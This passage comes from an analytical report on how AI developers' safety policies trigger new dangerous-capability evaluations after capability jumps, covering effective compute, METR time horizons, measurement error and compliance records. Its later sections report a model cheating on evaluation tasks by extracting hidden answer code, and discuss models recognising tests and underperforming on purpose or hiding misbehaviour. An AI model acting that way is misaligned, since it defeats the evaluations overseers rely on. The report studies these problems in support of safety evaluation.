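The comparison also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI counted only the final run, but thought OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. It also noted that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller model's total. A developer that doesn't specify what counts as training could choose whichever count avoids the trigger.

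### Months as a stand-in for progress

Anthropic and Google DeepMind counted months of fine-tuning because their multiples left out most post-training gains, which Anthropic admitted it had no metric for. The six months in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also covered better prompting and agent software. Anthropic called finding a single measure for all of these gains an ongoing area of research.

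A calendar is easy to use and anyone can check it, but it can only replace a measurement if progress is fairly steady. If post-training improves a model threefold a year in compute-equivalent terms, the gain over six months is about 1.7-fold, and the clause is cautious. At tenfold a year the six-month gain is about 3.2-fold, and at 36-fold a year it reaches the sixfold trigger.

Post-training did speed up. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, or about 32-fold in six months. By Ord's square-root rule, that would help as much as letting the model think for five or six times as many tokens. Epoch AI doubted that this growth could last much more than a year, because reasoning training would soon take up most of the compute budget.

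Gains that arrive all at once are a bigger problem. If a developer adopted a method as valuable as o1's a week after finishing a full evaluation, the next evaluation would not be due for almost six months. A shorter interval would reduce the delay, but Anthropic had already found that quarterly testing left its teams too little time for good elicitation. It would be better to require a test after six months or when a new post-training method first goes into a flagship model, whichever comes first.

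### Three remedies

A developer could convert each gain into an equivalent increase in compute and multiply the total by it. This keeps the sixfold rule as written and puts a new tool on the same scale as a new pretraining run. To do this properly, the developer must maintain baseline models of different sizes and test them with and without each improvement. The size of the converted gain still depends on the test. In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on competition mathematics problems. A technique that adds 10 points is therefore equivalent to a 6.8-fold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, enough to set off the trigger, but only a 3.9-fold increase on the mathematics problems.

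Separate gains also overlap. A verifier and a better prompt may correct the same mistakes, so multiplying their gains probably overstates the total, though Davidson and colleagues had too little data to say by how much. The conversion to training compute also fails for some tasks, such as running code over many steps, because no amount of extra compute would let a plain language model match the agent's score. For these tasks, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another. Such tasks matter most for loss of control, the only risk that NAVER's sixfold rule covered.

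Evaluators can avoid the conversion by testing the complete system. They give the model the best tools, agent software and thinking budget they can, and see what it achieves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. Anthropic also promised to consider the prompting, fine-tuning and agent software that a realistic attacker could use. Such testing takes skilled labour and a lot of computing, since agent methods can multiply the cost of an answer by 80 or 100.

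If evaluators give the new tools to both the new model and the reference model, they learn how much the model itself has improved, but the contribution of the tools largely cancels out. To include that contribution, they have to compare the new system with the reference system as it stood at its last full evaluation. Both comparisons are worth running, because a weak result in the old evaluation may only mean that the testers lacked good tools.

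Even a thorough test covers only the techniques that exist when evaluators run it. Developers can allow for later techniques in their safety margin. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included room for gains in the months after testing, when customers might fine-tune a model or thieves might steal and improve it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend this approach, and they cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10 percent of the time.

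With a fourfold testing interval and 1.5-fold growth during the evaluation, a developer needs a sixfold margin before allowing for any later technique. To absorb another tenfold improvement, it would need a 60-fold margin. At recent growth rates, a warning would then come 14 to 18 months before ordinary progress reached the dangerous level. Few companies would hold back a model for that long because of an invention that might never come. Anthropic also could not calculate its margin with confidence. In its 2024 review, it said it had relied on observation and rough predictions, and that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

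A margin still helps guard against mistakes. A member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said that the company's evaluations had elicited significantly less capability than the models had, but that the models were so far below the capability thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. A developer whose models are close to a threshold could not make that argument.

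For most developers, the complete system is the best thing to test, with a modest margin added for what the testers missed. Compute-equivalent gain is more useful as a quick check on whether a new technique improves capabilities enough to justify running the full test early.

### When nobody retrains the model

A model can become more capable after release without being changed. Chain-of-thought prompting requires only a different prompt, and anyone with access to a model can write agent software for it. Downloading one such program, LATS, could in effect give GPT-3.5 users most of a generation's improvement. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train.

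A rule triggered only by new training runs will miss gains made without further training, because there is no new checkpoint to compare. Even a rule that covers post-training will miss improvements that come from users. The duty to publish an extra analysis under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not clearly extend to a new tool for an old model, though the next regular Risk Report should include the change. The EU's Code of Practice explicitly covers such changes.

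High running costs offer little protection. A method that multiplies the cost of each answer by 80 may be too expensive for a commercial service, but someone planning an attack may need only one good answer. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant agreed that models' current tasks cost so little to run that the amount of run-time computing would hardly matter if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous.

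Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how customers use their models and restrict access if someone is building a dangerous enhancement. This could reduce the need for a large safety margin. Such monitoring works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, since nobody can monitor or withdraw a copy that others have downloaded or stolen.

A developer can also re-test the released model on fixed dates with the best publicly available prompts and agent software. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for preliminary assessments of existing models as well as new ones "as needed", which is a looser commitment than fixed dates. The developer should compare each result with the model's score at release, so that successive small gains are counted together.

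## Measuring the jump from test results

A developer can also look for a sixfold rise in a model's test results, without converting anything to compute. Test results can reflect every kind of improvement, including better post-training and tools, but "six times as capable" has no definite meaning on most test scales.

A multiple makes sense only on a scale with a true zero and units of equal size. Length has both, so a six-metre rope is six times as long as a one-metre rope, whatever the unit. The Celsius scale has equal units, but its zero is the freezing point of water, not a true zero. The ratio of 30 to 5 degrees Celsius is 6, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 86 and 41, a ratio of 2.1.

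### Percentage scores

A score of 20 percent has no room to rise sixfold, but a score near zero can rise by a much larger multiple. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.50 percent in March 2026 and a score of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. That is a 60-fold rise in four months, largely because the first score was so close to zero. The first edition of the foundation's March results gave the best score as 0.37 percent, which would make the rise 82-fold.

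In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up. Its gain over Opus 5 was slightly larger in percentage points than Opus 5's gain since March, but its score was only 2.1 times Opus 5's. A sixfold trigger on this benchmark would have fired in July but not in September.

Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no upper limit, unlike percentage scores. A score of 20 percent gives odds of 0.25, and multiplying those odds by six gives a score of 60 percent. From 90 percent, a sixfold rise in odds gives 98.2 percent. But near zero, odds nearly equal percentage scores, and the March-to-July rise on ARC-AGI-3 is 86-fold when measured in odds. For a test that models almost always fail, a developer would do better to choose a score in advance, such as 10 percent, and run the evaluation when a model reaches it.

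A benchmark is saturated once models answer nearly every question correctly, and it can then no longer measure improvement. A developer that relies on one benchmark must therefore keep replacing it, but a ratio between scores on two different benchmarks is meaningless.

### Composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It uses the statistical model from which Ho and colleagues derived their capability score *C*. Each benchmark also has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and a system's expected score on it is:

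score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a steeper slope means scores rise faster around that point. A fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. The systems do not all have to take the same tests. If an old and a middling system took an easy benchmark, and the middling system and a new one took a hard benchmark, the middling system's results make it possible to compare the old system with the new one.

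The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The gap of 20 points is meaningful because it is twice as large as a gap of 10, but the ratio of 1.15 is meaningless because Epoch AI could just as well have chosen 30 and 50. If a company promised a new evaluation after a sixfold rise in its index score, a successor to GPT-5 would need 900 points to trigger it.

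Gaps between scores can be meaningfully divided by one another, so growth rates can be compared. Anthropic has its own version of the index, and it shared scores for unreleased models for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the main result, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a trigger based on raw compute would not have detected the acceleration.

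A developer can convert a gain on such an index into a compute-equivalent gain. Ho and colleagues found an average slope of 0.168, so a sixfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 6, or about 0.30, to a model's capability on their scale.

The conversion adds a large error, because that slope is based on three Llama families whose results vary widely. A gain of 0.30 is equivalent to about 4 times the compute for Llama 2, 5 times for the original Llama and 20 times for Llama 3.1. Errors in the capability scores add to this. If a developer overestimates the gain by 0.05, the compute multiple will be about 35% too high.

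A sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to roughly 7 to 9 points on the published index. This assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold to 30-fold a year, as estimated earlier, and that the best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the period since September 2024. A developer could avoid the conversion by writing a point gain directly into its rule, but it would have to say which edition of the index it was using, because the fitted scores change as Epoch AI adds results.

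### METR's time horizon

The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best candidate for a literal sixfold measure. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50 percent. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works. Working time has a true zero and equal units, so a model with a six-hour horizon can handle tasks six times as long as a model with a one-hour horizon can at the same success rate.

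METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relied on estimates. Each model tries each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) explains in an analysis of its modelling assumptions, it then fits a curve for the chance *p* that the model completes a task of length *t*, which can be written as:

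p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a β of about 0.6. With that β, a sixfold rise in the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by 6^0.6, or about 2.9. If the old model completed a task a quarter of the time, the new one would complete it about half the time.

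A sixfold rise is 2.6 doublings. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a sixfold rise would take about 7.5 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, so a sixfold rise would take about 10 months. It would take nearly 17 months at METR's 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019.

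Equal proportional increases in the time horizon do not always represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that it nearly did, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sixfold rise from 5 minutes to 30 may reflect little progress, while a rise from 1 hour to 6 should reflect much more.

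Fithian's result is a problem for a trigger that treats every sixfold rise alike. It matters less for a developer at today's frontier, whose models are well past the flat region, but a small developer with a model at 5 minutes can expect some false alarms.

### How uncertain one ratio is

METR's January 2026 table lists horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months after 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 5.3, so with 3.7 Sonnet as the reference model, a fourfold trigger would have fired but a sixfold trigger would not have.

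The published 95 percent intervals are 32 to 106 minutes for the earlier model and 170 to 729 for the later one. If the errors were independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of later to earlier would be about 2.1 to 14, and there would be around a 40 percent chance that the true ratio was six or more.

The errors are correlated, however, because both models took the same tasks. If METR's one-hour tasks were unusually easy for AI systems, both horizons would come out too high, and some of the error would cancel in the ratio. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to 2.7–10.5. The errors cannot cancel completely, because the first estimate depends largely on tasks of around an hour and the second on tasks of several hours.

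METR computes each model's interval separately, by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random, so an outsider can't tell from its table how the two models' estimates are correlated. A developer can get an interval for the ratio itself by redrawing one set of tasks for both models, calculating the ratio, and repeating this a few thousand times.

Even a wide interval can rule out a sixfold rise. In late 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5. GPT-5's interval was 68 to 281 minutes on the task suite used at the time. Dividing the top of the new interval by the bottom of the old one gives 5.1, so even the largest increase consistent with both intervals would not have met the sixfold trigger.

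The published intervals do not cover every source of error. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier models' horizons less. If it had lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 percent and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the ratio would have fallen from 5.3 to 4.3.

The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the original GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The ratio between the two estimates went from 26 to 61, although neither model had changed. Removing the few publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. If a reference model's horizon stayed at two hours, the increase measured against it would fall from about sixfold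 to about 3.5-fold.

Different test suites can give very different multiples. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, using an AI model's predictions of how long people would take. It estimates 6.2 hours for OpenAI's o1-preview and 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, a sixfold rise in 17 months. METR's estimates, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), are 40 minutes for the slightly later o1 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, an 18-fold rise in less time.

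Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower and raises the 50 percent horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled. A developer that used only the 50 percent horizon could therefore see the multiple fall after a real improvement in reliability.

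It makes sense to track both horizons. An attacker who can try many times may need to succeed only occasionally, so a 50 percent success rate is already a demanding standard for some kinds of misuse. The higher success rate is more relevant for a model that has to escape human control unnoticed, because it may get only one attempt.

### When the tests run out

METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it introduced in January. A sixfold rise from any time horizon above 2 hours 40 minutes therefore ends in the unreliable range. For example, METR reported a horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Six times that is 32 hours, and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

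To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks that could set an upper limit on its ability, and the interval around its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. The human times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more, and it found that about one in five of its estimated times is off by more than a factor of four.

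Cheating can matter even more than the shortage of hard tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Multiple of a 5-hour reference |
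|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.3x |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 14x |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 54x |

The second estimate is 6.3 times the first, so the choice of scoring rule alone could determine whether a sixfold trigger fired. METR did not consider any of the figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

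None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer key as the skill being tested. If the result depends on this choice, the developer should repair the faulty tasks and run them again. Until then, it should assume the trigger has fired, because the low figure does not show that the rise is below sixfold.

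METR updated its time-horizon results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that depend on judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Longer tasks leave more room to measure a sixfold increase, but open-ended ones are harder to score consistently, which makes a precise ratio difficult to obtain.

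Models may also be improving faster on tests than in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that progress on messier work inside AI companies has been much slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Despite this rapid progress, these rates put the agents' 50 percent horizon at no more than a few hours.

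If test results exaggerate progress in real work, a safety trigger based on them errs mostly on the side of caution, because the developer runs an evaluation earlier than it needed to. Naam's criticism is also weaker for computer hacking, where an attacker can often check automatically whether an exploit works.

### A workable trigger

A developer should use several measures, since they fail in different ways. An effective-compute estimate from pretraining loss misses gains from post-training, a capability index can hide a jump in one subject, and a time horizon becomes unreliable when the tasks are too easy for the model. The developer also has to decide, before it sees any results, how to combine the measures. Otherwise it can choose whichever measure has risen least.

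METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, requires more intensive evaluations if a model scores at or above the level set for any one benchmark in a list. After that, it requires a full evaluation at every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months.

Letting any one measure trigger a full evaluation is safe but produces many false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 41 percent. Requiring two measures to fire lowers this to 8 percent, but the developer may then ignore a real jump in a single area. A reasonable compromise is to run the full evaluation when a general measure fires, and to test one domain thoroughly when only that domain's measure fires.

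For general measures, the rule should use the upper end of the ratio's interval, not the central estimate, so that a full evaluation is due unless the developer can show that the rise was less than sixfold. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have needed an evaluation relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the interval extends well past six, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not have needed one relative to GPT-5. The disadvantage is that a nearly saturated suite gives such wide intervals that almost every new model will trigger an evaluation, though this also gives the developer a reason to pay for harder tasks.

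Repeated runs narrow the interval, especially when successes are rare. If the reference model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts and the new model in 12 of 100, the ratio is six, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.4 to 26. With 1,000 attempts each at the same success rates, the interval runs from 3.8 to 9.6. This calculation treats the attempts as independent. Repeating the same few tasks reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't show whether those tasks were a good sample, so the developer also needs more tasks.

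Changing the test software can also distort the ratio. When METR switched to new evaluation software, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, although the model was the same. METR now runs a model on each task six times and checks whether it cheated and whether it had enough tokens to finish. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so it can be repeated for each major post-training run but not for every checkpoint.

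A model might also recognise that it is in a test and do worse on purpose. The ratio stays about right if the reference model and its successor both hold back to the same degree, but it is too low if only the newer model can recognise the test. METR saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, so this is now a realistic possibility.

To check for underperformance, evaluators can read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, and disguise some tasks as ordinary work to see whether scores rise. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few similar tasks. If the score rises sharply after very little training, the model probably already had the skill. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model, so an outside evaluator can make some of these comparisons. When two versions of a test give different scores,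 the developer should use the higher one for the trigger. Finding no signs of underperformance is still only weak evidence that the model isn't holding back. METR warned that future models that show less misbehaviour may just have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators also need separate tests for each dangerous domain, because an average across domains can almost completely hide a jump in one of them. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that recent models had moved above the earlier trend on its hacking tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its own trend. If a model's measured capability increases 12-fold in hacking and 1.5-fold in each of five other areas, the geometric mean is a 2.1-fold increase, well below a sixfold trigger.

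Abilities can be just as uneven within one field. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A test of "AI research" made up mostly of the first kind of task would produce a much higher score than one made up mostly of the second.

METR's template sets separate levels for weapons, hacking and AI research, using inexpensive tests such as questions about laboratory protocols. Google may likewise add light domain tests to the general benchmarks in its material capability change assessment. For these tests, a fixed score is usually a better trigger than a multiple because, as with ARC-AGI-3, early scores may be close to zero. A developer could require a thorough hacking evaluation when a model first completes 10 percent of a set of realistic attacks, and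 again at 30 and 60 percent, even if its general capability has not changed since the last full evaluation.

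## Carrying out the extra evaluation and showing that it was done

Once a measurement reaches the set multiple, the developer must declare that a full evaluation is due, choose which version of the model to test, prepare it, and decide whether to continue training during the evaluation. Anthropic published the most detailed instructions for these steps in 2023 and loosened them the following year. Outsiders can confirm only a small part of what any developer did under such rules.

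### Declaring the trigger and choosing a checkpoint

The people who take the measurement are best placed to declare the trigger, because a fixed number leaves them little to decide. The date on which the model passes the threshold also matters. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming "notably more capable" than the reference model. That month began when the model passed the threshold, even if nobody had noticed yet. If a developer measured its models only every two months, the deadline could pass before anyone knew the model had crossed the threshold.

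Version 2.2 called for evaluators to test models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. In 2023, Anthropic had judged that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove such training for less than 1 percent of what the model cost to train. A developer therefore has to keep an unreleased version that does not refuse, and test the release version separately to find out whether its safeguards work.

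After each post-training run, Google compares checkpoints with the last one that went through a full assessment. This is a sound reference, and the choice matters most when training continues during the tests. Suppose the reference model has an effective compute of 1 unit, evaluators test a checkpoint at 6 units, and training has reached 9 units by the time they finish. The tested checkpoint becomes the new reference, so the next sixfold trigger is at 36 units. Counting from the newest checkpoint instead would move the trigger to 54 units, six times the level of an untested model.

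### Testing an unfinished model

A large training run can pass the sixfold mark long before it ends. If effective compute grows in proportion to the number of operations, a run that will finish at 10 times the reference model's effective compute passes the mark after 60 percent of its operations, and a run that will finish at 40 times passes it after 15 percent.

Unfinished models can be worth stealing. Anthropic applied its 2023 standard to models at any stage of training, including between pretraining and safety training, and took into account that a thief might fine-tune a stolen copy.

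These models do worse on tests than their knowledge would suggest. A model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of following instructions, so it may respond to a question about a laboratory protocol with a list of similar questions. It has not practised using tools or checking its own work over a long task. Anthropic also warned that performance might not rise linearly with compute in the middle of training, and some of a run's gains usually come near the end.

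Brief fine-tuning can teach a model to follow instructions and call tools in the right format, which may be enough for a test of knowledge, but it cannot reproduce a long stage of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model covered abilities that extra post-training could bring out for less than 1 percent of the total training cost. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes a pipeline in which reinforcement learning alone took 17 percent of compute. Testers with a 1 percent budget could give a half-trained model only about a seventeenth of that reinforcement learning, although the early part probably brings a disproportionate share of the benefit.

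A developer can estimate what is missing from an unfinished model's results by giving the same brief fine-tuning to an early checkpoint of the reference model. Suppose that checkpoint completed 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the finished reference model completed 20 percent. If the new model completes 15 percent after the same fine-tuning, evaluators should expect roughly 30 percent from the finished version and compare that figure with the alert threshold. The estimate will be too low if the developer has improved its post-training since the reference model. Anthropic suggested adjusting task difficulty to allow for an unfinished model's limitations.

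Testing early has one advantage. The model has not yet learned to refuse, so refusals do not hide what it can do.

Anthropic also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training began, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were not binding, but they are useful for planning. A developer that knows how much compute a run will use can work out roughly when it will pass the sixfold mark and have evaluators ready by then.

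### How long the tests take and whether training continues

A full evaluation under version 2.2 had four parts. Anthropic had to:

- make a convincing case that it had identified the main ways in which the model could lead to catastrophe;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get dangerous results from it;
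- forecast how further training and elicitation might change the results before the next round.

A month is a tight schedule for all this, and Anthropic said only that it should "ideally" be enough.

But for a fast run, even a month is too long if training continues. In the earlier example, a 100-day run crosses the danger point on day 60, and a fourfold trigger starts the tests on day 40. A 30-day evaluation would end on day 70, with effective compute already 17 percent above the danger point.

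A developer could choose a stopping point in advance rather than rely on the safety margin alone. In the same example, the developer could train until day 55, when the model is at 92 percent of the dangerous level, and then pause until the result arrives. The chips would be idle or free for other work for 15 days instead of 30.

The usual interval is also too long if a model tests just below a capability threshold. A model at 80 percent of the threshold would be at 3.2 times the threshold after another fourfold increase. Version 2.2 let the Responsible Scaling Officer set a lower limit, which for this model would have to be below 1.25-fold, with a margin for measurement error. The policy gave no figure and did not require the officer to set a limit.

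### What happens after a bad result

Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic would first check whether it had already built the security measures for the next safety level. If so, it would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause training and analyse how dangerous the model was. The next step depended on what it found:

- If the tests had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new ones and update its policy before resuming training.
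- If the model was close to the next level of danger, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level in its policy and put the security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would decide whether to delete them. A review would follow, and then a change of policy, such as more frequent tests.
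- If a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for an emergency. It expected the safety margin to make a complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

The best feature of this procedure is that training stops before the analysts start debating the result. A pause pressures them to conclude that the tests were too cautious, but without one the company could train past the danger point while they deliberated. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to partners in the meantime.

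Anthropic's 2023 rules did let the company "retroactively declare red lines green", as one commenter on its announcement of version 2.0 objected. But Anthropic could resume training only after changing the policy, which required its board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Version 2.2 put the burden on Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, upgrade the safeguards, and check whether the model needed an even stronger set. Until the upgrade was ready, it could use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards for the models it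 considered relevant.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision under version 2.2. They had to inform the board and the Trust before a deployment, but did not need their approval. The commenter who had criticised the 2023 rules thought the new ones were worse, because everything now depended on the personal judgement of executives with strong commercial reasons to release the model. Another commenter replied that the executives could only approve or reject a report in which staff had already argued that the model was below the threshold, and that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either. The first commenter withdrew those points but still thought the conditions had become vaguer.

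That remaining criticism is fair. In 2023, Anthropic set a pass mark of 50 percent on a list of autonomy tasks. In 2024, it replaced prespecified tests with a general requirement to make the case, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

Google has always left more open. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind would write a response plan once a model passed the early-warning tests, taking into account the results, any further risks and how it intended to deploy the model. Under version 3.1, Google first assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and then draws up the plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. If Google considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Anthropic's 2023 rules allowed a similar correction,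 but only while training was paused. Google does not require a pause while it analyses the result.

When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release, not before internal use or further training. The weights need the recommended level of security, or another level that Google judges adequate, for example because it matches the protection of comparable models. A sixfold jump during training could therefore lead Google to protect the weights better against theft without slowing the run.

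### The record of compliance

Anthropic's review of its first year, published in October 2024, is the clearest account of how a developer applied a capability-jump trigger. The three-day delay is the only definite timing breach in it. Anthropic also reported replacing the autonomy tasks listed in its policy with others it considered a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required a formal amendment, so the change was at most an arguable breach. The other two shortfalls, in elicitation and the safety margin, concerned the quality of the tests.

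None of the four was a missed fourfold increase. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic conducted the review itself and did not include any measured increases that a reader could check.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section on compliance with the policy. In the passage quoted in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Anthropic concluded that the model did not need a full assessment because it met neither the fourfold nor the six-month condition relative to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic still ran evaluations under the policy.

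An outsider can confirm about half of that conclusion. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so fewer than six months had plausibly passed since its assessment. But the quoted passage gives no figure for effective compute, and neither do public test results. Windsurf, which makes a software development platform, reported that Opus 4.1 was "one standard deviation" better than Opus 4 on its tests of junior developers' work. Nobody can convert that improvement into a compute multiple without knowing how scores on those tests rise with compute.

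Anthropic described its dangerous-capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as "mandated" by the policy. This suggests that it considered a full assessment due in both cases, although the word does not indicate which condition applied. If Opus 4.5 was the reference model for Opus 4.6, the six-month condition is an unlikely reason, because the two releases were less than three months apart. That would leave a fourfold rise or the discretion of the Responsible Scaling Officer, but this is inferred from the dates, and Anthropic did not report it.

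Anthropic dropped the multiple in 2026 and has since made the comparison in words. In its system card for Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model. But without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most of the hacking tests. Whether a new model counts as an advance can therefore depend on which model it is compared with. Anthropic also described Claude Sonnet 5.5 as no more capable than its most advanced models, and less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests.

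Google's sixfold rule, which was only an aim, has no comparable public record. No known Google model card or safety report gives a measured multiple of effective compute relative to an earlier model.

OpenAI's doubling rule was a firmer commitment, and it was still in force when the company released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That model used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which is more than three doublings. OpenAI may have owed fewer than three rounds of tests during the run, because it had evaluated other models since GPT-4, including GPT-4o and o1, and has not published their effective compute. It may also have run tests that it kept internal. The lack of published results is a good reason to ask OpenAI what it did, but it does not establish a breach.

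In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's move to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval since the first version, so dropping the fourfold trigger did not breach the policy's terms. However, such a right lets a company remove a trigger just before it becomes burdensome. A developer could guard against this by promising that any weakening of the rule will take effect only after the current training run has ended and its last required evaluation is complete.

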